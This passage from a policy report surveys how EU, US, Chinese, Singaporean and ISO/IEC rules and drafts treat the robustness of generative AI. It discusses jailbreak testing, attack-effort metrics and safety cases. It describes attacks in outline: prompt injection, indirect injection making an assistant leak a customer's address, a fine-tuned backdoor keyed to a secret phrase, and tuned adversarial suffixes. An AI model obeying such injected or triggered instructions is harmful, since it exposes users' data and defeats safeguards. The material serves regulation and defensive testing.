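Article 15 may never fully apply to some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify high-risk products for which other EU laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements for them.

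### What a model's provider owes the company that uses it

The Omnibus also strengthens the rules on passing information along the supply chain. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and give access for testing where relevant. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine.

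These rules could give integrators the evidence they now lack, such as attack success rates by entry point. But the European Union doesn't specify which test results a supplier must share. The duty to make a written agreement applies to general-purpose models released under an open-source licence, although other open-source components are exempt. A developer probably couldn't make such an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

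Outside bodies will check some high-risk systems before sale, and the Omnibus lists the kinds of AI that each body can seek approval to check. There is one code for ordinary machine learning on text, another for generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models, and a third for agents. The codes are separate because these systems need different expertise, but they are based on the technology rather than the form of the output. If the insurer's letter sorter were part of a high-risk system, it would fall under the generative code, even though a tester can treat it as a classifier because it has six fixed labels.

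### Article 55 and the missing robustness duty

Article 55 applies to the model itself, but only if it has systemic risk. The AI Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the text, which requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking the model to find weaknesses, as part of this evaluation. Its other duties are to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

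An accompanying recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats to consider, which covers jailbreaks. Another, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, calls for evaluation, in particular before the model first goes on the market, with internal or independent external testing as appropriate. Neither passage sets a maximum attack success rate, a number of attempts or a budget for the attacker. A provider that sends each prohibited request once and a provider that searches for universal jailbreaks for months could both say they had carried out adversarial testing.

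Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty in Article 55 to make a model robust against accidental changes. A provider must test whether somebody can trick the model into helping with a weapon, but need not test whether the model's medical advice changes when a question contains typing errors or is in African American English. Providers of models without systemic risk have no robustness or cybersecurity duty under the Act. If a model is part of a high-risk system, the rules for both the model and the system apply.

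This division can reasonably be defended, because an acceptable drop in performance depends on the use, whereas prohibited help with a weapon is unacceptable in almost any product. But Nolte and colleagues don't find this reasoning in the Act, and suggest that the omission may instead result from complicated political negotiations. The division also has a disadvantage: a company building a product on a closed model can measure the model's sensitivity to dialect but can't retrain it. Requiring providers to publish such measurements, but not to reach a set score, would help that company, and providers wouldn't have to predict every use.

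### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet Article 55. The three-part code was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code voluntary but suggests that the chapter may influence expectations worldwide. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

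The chapter requires signatories to elicit a model's full capability during evaluations. A model may fail a dangerous task because it got too little computing time or a poor prompt, while a determined criminal would keep trying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The methods must also match what misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. They may include fine-tuning the model or giving it more computing time, tools or better prompts.

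The number of attempts is one such setting. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what several developers report, and some of the results are "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts would therefore score about 67% if the attempts were independent.

Elicitation changes the prompt, the tools and even the weights to find out how strong a model's dangerous capabilities can become, whereas a Part 3 robustness assessment changes the input to measure how far performance drops. A safety case needs both, because a weak safeguard matters little if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

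The chapter also commits signatories to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. This comes closer to a robustness requirement than anything in Article 55. However, each signatory decides what counts as enough by setting its own criteria for acceptable risk. If read strictly, the commitment would be very hard for providers of open-weight models to meet, since Hossain and colleagues found that none of the 21 models they tested kept its safeguards under the most harmful tampering. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that the code, like the Act, leaves robustness underspecified.

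Signing the code doesn't prove that a provider complies with the law. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Under the Omnibus, codes give no such presumption, although providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

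Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over products whose provider belongs to the same group as the underlying model's provider. A company's chat service and the model behind it will therefore usually have the same supervisor, which makes their test results easier to compare.

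### A legal test for safeguards

The most specific EU rule on the robustness of generative AI is part of a ban that starts on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It applies whether or not the system is high-risk, and regardless of how much computing went into its training.

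A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material. A provider of a general image generator can also break it if two conditions hold:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

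According to the Omnibus's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A test that used only plain requests would therefore be too weak, because a user can foreseeably try a paraphrase, another language or a known jailbreak. Passing a test before release is also not enough, because there is a duty to correct misuse.

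Several terms still need a numerical threshold or a clearer definition. Suppose an altered prompt defeats the safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. A user with a script could reproduce the result, but an ordinary user probably couldn't, and the rule doesn't specify which kind of user counts. It is also unclear whether a short fine-tuning run on downloaded weights is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, providers of open-weight image generators will have to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning or keep the relevant concepts out of the training data.

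Testing is legally risky because a successful attack could produce illegal material. The recitals state that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent testing where national law provides a defence, so testers have to check the law of each country where they work.

### NIST's profile and its list of attacks

NIST published the Generative AI Profile, also called AI 600-1, in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile covers robustness in its suggested actions rather than as one of its 12 risks, which include false statements presented with confidence, harmful bias and weak information security. For example, NIST advises organisations not to infer a system's general performance from narrow or anecdotal tests, to simulate attacks such as prompt injection, and to verify that fine-tuning hasn't damaged safety controls.

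All three suggestions fit the evidence on language models. But the profile is voluntary, and an organisation can follow it without choosing a metric or a limit. The profile may also change, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended revising the framework it is based on.

In March 2025, NIST also updated AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. For predictive systems, the main groups are evasion, in which an altered input causes a wrong output; poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training; and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, NIST discusses supply chain attacks, attacks typed directly into the prompt, and instructions hidden in outside material. It also adds making the system help with misuse, an attacker's aim that has no counterpart for a classifier.

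An assessor can use this list to find gaps in a test plan. For example, the misclassification rate in ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft covers evasion but not misuse. The taxonomy names these attacks but doesn't set an acceptable success rate for any of them.

### China's pass marks

China's requirements are unusual because they include specific figures. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued them in February 2024 for providers that need the regulator's approval to offer a generative service to the public. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

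| What the test measures | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Refusals of questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusals of questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third limit guards against over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would pass the second. The questions the service should answer include some about Chinese history, beliefs and ethnic groups, which are close to subjects it must handle carefully.

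The limits, like the thresholds in ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft, don't account for sampling error. A service that refuses 285 of 300 prohibited questions passes with exactly 95%, although its true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 92% to 97%. A service that gives acceptable replies 89% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing the first test by giving at least 900 acceptable replies out of 1,000.

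The limits are also too loose to stop persistent users. If a service has an independent 5% chance of answering each prohibited question, someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The provider also builds the question bank and so has considerable control over how hard the test is, which means two services with 96% refusal rates may have been tested on very different questions.

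The 31 risks include discrimination, infringement of privacy and content that the authorities consider contrary to "core socialist values". The test therefore measures how well a service both follows state censorship and avoids harm, and a pass doesn't mean that other countries would consider the service safe. Another country could use the same structure, with minimum samples and limits in both directions, but change which outputs count as acceptable.

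### Singapore's starter kit

In May 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It concerns the finished application rather than the model, so it suits the furniture shop better than Article 55 or the Code of Practice does. It covers four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

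The shop could use the kit to check whether its assistant invents a returns policy or reveals another customer's address. It would have to choose its own pass marks. That is reasonable for a kit that covers many kinds of application, but it makes results from different companies hard to compare. The shop would also have to add its own test for sensitivity to typing errors and rewording, because that isn't one of the four risks.

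## Which new standards are being written for generative AI?

Singapore has also proposed an international specification for testing generative AI. It is one of at least nine drafts that bear on the robustness of language models or image generators. ISO/IEC's AI committee, SC 42, is writing these drafts, and JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing others to support the AI Act. In July 2026, SC 42 had 48 standards under development and JTC 21 had 35, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

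None of the published scopes redefines robustness for generative AI. Most of the drafts treat robustness as a matter of testing, quality or security.

| International draft | Subject | Latest known stage | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-8 | Systems that answer prompts with text | Working group had a draft, June 2026 | Testing |
| TS 42119-7 | Simulated attacks on any AI system | In development, July 2026 | Testing and security |
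| 26200 | Evaluation of large language models | New project, February 2026 | Testing |
| 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | Approved with comments, February 2026 | Quality |
| 25590 | Output quality of generative AI | In development, July 2026 | Quality |
| 25059 (revision) | Quality models for AI | In development, July 2026 | Quality |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | In development, July 2026 | Risk |
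| TS 25864 | Resilience of AI systems | Project begun, February 2026 | Resilience |
| 22989 (amendment) | Terms for generative AI | Approved with comments, December 2025 | Vocabulary |

### Singapore's proposal for testing text generators

TS 42119-8 would cover "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, such as chatbots and programs that summarise documents. ISO publishes a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or countries aren't ready to agree on a full International Standard. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that SC 42 considered the proposal at its April 2026 plenary in Singapore. The specification is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable between organisations and countries. In June, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00 (new project registered).

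According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, the proposed standard is needed because organisations assess these systems inconsistently and companies that develop models are asking for common methods. Existing AI testing standards apply to every kind of system, so they give no specific guidance on generated text. The proposal adds that text generators need different methods because their output is "less bounded and predictable". Several ISO/IEC 24029 clauses don't fit an open chat model for the same reason.

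The proposal lists risks such as false statements, toxic text, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data, but doesn't mention robustness. It treats safety as part of quality. It would cover both benchmarks, which score a system against criteria the tester sets in advance, and red teaming, in which people or models search for prompts that expose weaknesses. Assessing jailbreaks requires both a fixed test, such as the MLCommons benchmark, and a search for new attacks.

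The specification would describe what a good assessment must achieve but would not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This could undermine the aim of comparable results. Suppose two companies each report no prohibited replies, one after 100 independent prompts and the other after 10,000. With 95% confidence, the first company's failure rate is below about 3% and the second's is below about 0.03%. Even without a minimum, a specification could require every company to report how many prompts it used and how many times it tried each one.

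Red teaming under TS 42119-8 would include only attacks made through prompts, not techniques such as poisoning the training data. The two kinds of attack can be hard to separate. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers used fine-tuning to add a weakness that appeared only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The scope also excludes image generators, and probably the furniture shop assistant's refunds, because a refund is an action, not text.

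### Red teaming for all AI systems

TS 42119-7 has a wider scope. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 to provide "technology-agnostic" guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system, so it could include poisoned training data and attacks on image generators. The guidance would cover how to choose risks and attack methods, how to plan and run an assessment, how to report results, and when in a system's life red teaming is useful.

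The published scope doesn't mention success rates, the attacker's budget or a passing threshold. Common reporting rules would still make jailbreak results easier to compare. But guidance for every technology has to suit both testers who alter pixels and testers who write persuasive stories, so it may be too general to specify how either group should measure results.

TS 42119-8 is supposed to build on TS 42119-7 and ISO/IEC 23282. Its abstract calls both "existing standards", but SC 42 was still working on them in July 2026. A delay to either could therefore delay TS 42119-8, or leave it without the methods it is supposed to use.

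### Drafts on quality, risk and resilience

ISO/IEC 23282 would be the most useful of the quality drafts to someone applying ISO/IEC 24029-3, which refers to it for metrics on language tasks. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it would explain how to choose, apply and interpret methods for evaluating language systems, and set requirements for applying its metrics. The draft covers how well a system does its job, not how it responds to perturbations, but a tester could apply the same metric to original and altered prompts and calculate the drop in score.

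ISO/IEC 25590 would give guidance on the quality of generative AI output. If it explained how to decide whether an output is good enough, it could help the hospital write its acceptable-output set. The revision of ISO/IEC 25059 is broader. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* describes it as a set of quality characteristics with common terminology, which organisations can use to check that their requirements are complete. For example, a company could notice that it had set a target for accuracy but none for reworded prompts.

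ISO/IEC 26200 may overlap with TS 42119-8, so the two documents could recommend different tests for the same chat model. ETUC reports that ISO/IEC 26200 would define test methods and performance criteria for large language models and give guidance on bias, risk management and security. TS 25568 would also give guidance on the risks of generative AI.

TS 25864 concerns resilience, which in engineering usually means the ability to recover after something has gone wrong. Suppose a hidden instruction corrupts the shop assistant's memory. The assistant wasn't robust, because it didn't ignore the instruction, but it is resilient if it quickly returns to normal. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 17 February 2026, but its entry doesn't define resilience. ETUC had also listed a separate project on reliability in November 2025.

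The ISO/IEC 24029 series may also gain a Part 5. ISO/IEC received a proposal in May 2024 for this part, on applying the method to "other artificial intelligence algorithms". The title suggests algorithms other than neural networks, so Part 5 probably wouldn't solve the problems with language models.

### New terms for generative AI

A 2025 draft amendment to ISO/IEC's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, adds 17 definitions, including "large language model", "foundation model" and "diffusion model", but none for robustness. ETUC reports that national bodies approved the draft with comments. The European version is planned for publication in March 2027.

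The draft's new definition of "prompt" could confuse testers. It describes a prompt as an input that gives "overarching instructions on how to process the input", which fits the shop's system prompt better than a customer's question about a sofa. Elsewhere, the draft refers to both a "system prompt" and a "user prompt". A report that a model is robust to "changes in the prompt" could therefore mean that the tester altered the shop's instructions, the customer's question or both.

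### Europe's separate robustness standard

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft European standard, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the project's start date as 15 May 2025. JTC 21 expected to open the draft for public comment (the "enquiry" stage) on 11 February 2026. The working group reviewed the last requests for changes on 30 January and was due to send its final version to the European Commission in February.

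By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency and showed no part on robustness. On 4 August 2026, work began on prEN 18229-4 for accuracy and prEN 18229-5 for robustness. DIN still had an entry for Part 2 titled "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract was about transparency.

DIN's entries give no reason for the split, but it probably had more to do with organising the work than with a new idea of robustness. JTC 21 also separated logging, transparency and human oversight. Together with accuracy and robustness, these make five parts, which now match the order of items 3 to 7 in the Commission's request for standards, as listed by StandICT.eu, a European project that supports standards experts. Separate parts can also progress at different speeds, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, before the others.

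A shortage of experts may also have contributed to the split. StandICT.eu published an urgent call for specialists in accuracy and robustness, and ETUC reports that the Commission blamed delays to the AI Act standards largely on a lack of technical expertise. Neither source directly links the shortage to the split.

Little is known about the content of Part 5. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors, and Part 5 will probably do the same for robustness. The original plan also included a method for adapting the requirements to particular applications, but this was absent from the scope that JTC 21 had approved by November 2025. Without one, Part 5 could, like Article 15, leave an "appropriate" level of robustness undefined.

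Part 5 will also depend on Part 4. To test whether accuracy holds up under typing errors, a tester first needs a way to measure accuracy. If Part 4 includes no suitable measure for free text, Part 5 will have to include one.

### Adversarial inputs in the European cybersecurity draft

A separate CEN-CENELEC draft, *prEN 18282*, covers attacks and supports Article 15's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission had an earlier version redrafted, and the new one entered the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026. Publication is planned for January 2027.

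The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition covers a slightly altered photograph but not most jailbreaks, which change far more of the input.

Other definitions fill this gap. Model evasion is an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives a system instructions that conflict with its intended use. This includes jailbreaks. Indirect prompt injection covers hidden instructions such as the one in the sofa review.

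However, the draft covers generative AI in less detail than other subjects. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of five kinds of threat, including adversarial attacks. Threats to generative models get a single, undivided clause of at most two pages, according to its contents list. The draft also has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but says the document doesn't guarantee protection against every attack.

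The draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties, so it doesn't cover a nurse's typing error. Part 5 may cover only such accidents, which would match the narrower meaning of robustness that Nolte and colleagues find in the AI Act.

ETSI, another European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a standard on baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Because it addresses models directly, it may be a better fit than prEN 18282 for a company that supplies only a model. But it is still a security standard, and the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. Following EN 304 223 alone therefore wouldn't give a provider a presumption of compliance with the Act.

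The number of documents is a problem for companies. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) counted 886 standards and drafts from five committees on AI, information security and testing. For their project on safety-critical AI, they chose to study the first two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 in detail.

### One failure under several names

The scopes and definitions overlap enough for different teams to record the same failure under different names.

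| Failure | Possible names |
|---|---|
| A typing error leads the hospital's model to recommend 3,000 mg instead of 300 mg | Robustness failure (ISO/IEC 24029-3), inaccurate result (23282), poor output (25590) or hallucination (TS 42119-8) |
| A user gets a prohibited answer by putting the request in a story | Robustness failure (ISO/IEC 24029-3), direct prompt injection, model evasion or exploited model flaw (prEN 18282), or failure of safety alignment (22989 amendment) |
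| A hidden instruction makes the shop's assistant send out a customer's address | Indirect prompt injection (prEN 18282) or disclosure of sensitive data (TS 42119-8) |

"Resilience" has several meanings too. MLCommons uses it to mean how well a model withstands jailbreaks, Article 15 uses "resilient" to mean resistant to errors, and TS 25864 may use "resilience" to mean recovery.

These differences can hide a robustness problem. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 dose questions, and the model gets 40 wrong as originally written and 60 wrong when they contain typing errors. The accuracy team reports an error rate of 4%. If the quality team records all 60 errors on the mistyped questions as hallucinations, and the robustness team leaves them out to avoid counting them twice, nobody reports that typing errors raised the error rate from 4% to 6%.

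The committees know about this risk. The proposal for TS 42119-8 includes coordination with SC 42's language group, and JTC 21 has a forum that looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms in its drafts. Until the terms are settled, a company can record the original input, the change made to it, the output and the harm for every failure, then sort the results under whatever terms the final standards use.

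### What providers can do without a robustness standard

Article 15 will start to apply to companies that sell recruitment software on 2 December 2027, 16 months after work began on prEN 18229-5 (Part 5). The logging standard is due to be published about a year after its enquiry starts. At that pace, Part 5 would have to enter its enquiry by early December 2026 to be published in time. On the cybersecurity draft's timetable of about eight months, it could enter as late as the end of March 2027. The Commission would also have to accept the published standard.

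Under exceptional measures from October 2025, CEN and CENELEC can shorten the process by publishing certain AI standards without a final vote if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. If JTC 21 used this procedure for Part 5 and experts pointed out that its tests didn't work for free text, the first edition could still be published with that fault. The two bodies have also postponed new European AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, so a separate European standard on generative AI is unlikely soon.

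Providers must comply with Article 15 once it applies, even if no harmonised standard is available. BSI calls compliance with such standards "one possible way" to approach the Act. Without a harmonised standard, the recruitment company would have to justify its own tests and thresholds. It could use the procedure in ISO/IEC 24029-3, but that wouldn't give it a legal presumption of compliance. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the standards are ready. The guide refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the draft on transparency.

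## What could a robustness requirement for a general-purpose model say?

Neither ISO/IEC nor the European standards bodies have published a figure for how robust a general-purpose model must be. Researchers have suggested four ways to write a requirement: test only narrow products, measure the effort an attack takes, require a reasoned case for each serious harm, or supplement shared standards with sector-specific ones.

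### Testing only narrow products

Khlaaf would assess each intended use separately and offers a checklist for describing each one. It covers the application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves the system, protected characteristics such as age and language, and assets such as data and money. For the hospital's dose assistant, the description might name nurses as the users, typed questions and the dosing protocol as the inputs, and patient records as an asset. The assessor must consider every heading, even those that seem to pose no risk.

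A narrow use lets the assessor ask precise questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies that screen job applicants with language models. One is about white-fonting, in which an applicant hides text from human readers by making it white on a white page. Someone testing a general-purpose model might never think of this.

Guarantees also need a defined use. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a certified operating domain for agents that includes rules as well as physical limits. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it at certain hours. If the robot leaves its domain, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses, so a separate layer of software blocks any part of a plan that would take the robot outside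 it.

The main objection is that this approach leaves the model itself untested, although many people use chat models directly. Companies that build products on a model also depend on its provider. The recruitment paper advises them to ask what the provider discloses about the model's weaknesses and what protection the contract offers, but a small company may not get useful answers. A company also cannot make a product narrow just by describing its job in a system prompt, as Lei and colleagues showed. The approach therefore works for the insurer's letter sorter but not for an open chat model.

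### Measuring the attacker's effort

Security engineers describe a system's strength by its work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *Risk Under Pressure*. They point out that a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts.

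Their measure counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those needed to run the target model. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests. It covers a small model and a version with extra safety training.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Known templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
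| Rewriting by a second model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Added ending, tuned using the model's weights | Not reached in ten steps | 189.0 |

The extra training increased the effort needed for the first two attacks and reduced it for the third. An attacker can choose the easiest of the three, so the least effort an attacker needs rose by only 16%. A requirement based on effort therefore has to cover several kinds of attack and use the figure for the easiest one.

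Counting operations has drawbacks too. A larger model uses more computing per reply, so it looks harder to break even if it takes the same number of attempts. When the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider does that computing, not the attacker. The amounts of computing were also small. The attack with tuned endings took 3 to 10 hours on one chip for 200 requests, or about 1 to 3 minutes each.

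FAR.AI measures effort in dollars instead. Alongside its leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard relies only on defences that other developers already use, and governments could make it a condition for buying AI systems. Developers would find it hard to call such a standard unachievable, though FAR.AI describes it as only a minimum.

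An effort limit suits jailbreaks because they have no natural maximum size. The main objection is that the measured effort can fall as soon as somebody publishes a better attack. The measure also doesn't apply to accidents, since a nurse who makes a typing error isn't trying to break the model.

### Requiring a safety case for named harms

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, or that its safeguards have withstood enough testing to show that they reduce the risk to an adequate level.

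Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical assistant. The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm of a given type above a threshold. The developer supports it with narrower claims, including these:

- The assistant could add significantly to the harm only by helping inexperienced people along one identified route.
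- The testers are more skilled than those people, have at least the same resources and earn large rewards for success.
- The developer does not train the model on the testers' prompts, except through its routine repair of weaknesses.
- If the estimated risk rises towards the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

To turn test results into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues use the formula

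R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of time that people spend on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower the risk by using up the attacker's time.

Suppose experts expect ten attempts a year, half lasting one month and half lasting six. With safeguards, attackers spend two-thirds of their time trying to get past them, so a six-month attempt gets as far as a two-month attempt would without them.

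| Situation | Success in one month | Success in six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 3% | 0.165 |

The assistant adds 0.495 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.11 with them. The developer multiplies each figure by D and compares the result with the threshold.

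This approach connects a jailbreak test to the decision whether to release the model. Its weakness is that experts have to guess most of the inputs. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the protected assistant adds 1.1 successes, not 0.11. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is better than having no model.

The developer also writes the argument, so an independent reviewer needs to check it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A reviewer with these limits may be unable to challenge the developer's estimates.

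### Layering sector standards under shared ones

Tamponi and colleagues argue that what must stay stable, and under which changes, depends on the use, the data and the type of model. A standard for all AI systems therefore can't specify the tests. Their proposal has five parts:

1. Shared ("horizontal") standards define principles, terms, general good practice and the minimum evidence, and refer providers to more detailed standards.
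2. Domain-specific standards turn legal duties into measurable criteria for a field such as health care or education.
3. Each field has a taxonomy of perturbations. It maps them to the use, data and model, explains their root causes and suggests ways to reduce their effects at each stage of the system's life.
4. The European standards organisations maintain a repository that matches risks with current best practices and the limitations of those practices. Providers can propose new methods and share their experience, but these contributions remain informative until an official update.
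5. The repository also recommends benchmarks and sandboxes for each field. A sandbox is a controlled environment where a provider tests its system in realistic conditions under a public authority's supervision.

The repository is meant to keep benchmarks up to date, because a benchmark can become obsolete within months while a standard takes years to revise. Tamponi and colleagues also want separate sandboxes for different fields, even though the AI Act requires only general national ones.

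Tamponi and colleagues find support in the European Commission's formal request for standards, which allows specifications for particular fields and expects at least a range of technical options. The Commission's Joint Research Centre instead prefers a small number of shared standards, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues accept that this is more efficient, but think the resulting standards would be too generic to use.

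Data on AI agents support their case. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models in six fields and measured how often their tool calls were safe. The average was 56% in human resources and 54% in law, but only 20% in education. The paper says that no model reversed the ranking of the fields, but its figures show several reversals. For example, Claude did worst in software operations and GPT-5.2 in education. Still, every model was safest in human resources and law, so an average across fields would hide a large and fairly consistent difference.

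The main objection to sector standards is that a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. Its provider would have to meet every sector's standard or leave them all to the companies that build products with the model. Writing the standards would also require many more experts, and the European committees already have too few. Tamponi and colleagues argue that sector standards won't fragment the rules if they all build on the same shared ones. That is plausible, but they don't draft a standard for any sector or propose any thresholds, so nobody can yet judge how well the shared and sector standards would work together.

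### A sample requirement

A requirement can combine the four approaches. Suppose a provider runs a general-purpose chat model on its own servers and wants to show that the model won't give people substantial help with a biological weapon. The numbers in the sample below are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| Element | Sample requirement | What it corresponds to in Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
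| Configuration | The named model version with its usual system prompt, filters, tools and settings; separate tests for each configuration offered to customers | None of the three definitions |
| Range of prompts | Text conversations of up to 20 turns in English or Spanish, including paraphrases and typing errors in up to 5% of words | Intended domain and atypical circumstances |
| Prohibited outputs | Replies that experts rate at least 20% as helpful as those of the same model without safeguards | Expected behaviour |
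| Attacker's budget | Ten testers with 100 hours and $30,000 each, none of whom finds a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of the prohibited requests | Atypical circumstances |
| Failure rate | 3,000 prohibited requests per language, without deliberate attacks; the 95% upper bound on prohibited replies must be below 0.2% | A threshold set in advance |
| Over-refusal | 2,000 harmless biology questions; the 95% upper bound on refusals must be below 5% | Expected behaviour and a threshold |
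| New test | After any change to the weights, number format, system prompt, filters, tools or languages; after a confirmed universal jailbreak; or after six months | Clauses on deployment, monitoring and re-evaluation |

Several elements come from existing proposals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on each major configuration separately, because a provider may offer the same model with different safeguards. GovAI also wants providers to report how often they block harmless prompts. The helpfulness scale comes from Clymer and colleagues, who define an inexperienced attacker as having less than $30,000, and the 75% limit comes from FAR.AI.

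In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC asks an organisation to define the intended domain, which conditions the assessment covers and whether they fall inside or outside that domain, and, where the method needs it, the expected behaviour. Under the draft, resistance to attacks is part of robustness inside the domain, so every test in the sample falls inside it. The attacker's budget, measured in hours of work, fits awkwardly because the draft describes attacks as slight changes to an input. None of the three definitions covers the configuration, so a provider could document all three without stating which filters were switched on.

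The limit on failures is stricter than it looks. A model can give at most one prohibited reply in 3,000, because one gives an upper bound of 0.16% and two give 0.21%, which is over the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the limit, has a 56% chance of passing in one language and a 31% chance of passing in both. It would need a true rate of about 0.01% to have a 93% chance of passing in both. People should read all 6,000 replies, because at such low rates a few mistakes by a judge model could change the result. At 30 seconds per reply, this would take 50 hours.

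The sample requirement covers one kind of harm. It doesn't limit ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong dose after a typing error, so each product's own tests would have to cover those.

### Objections to the sample

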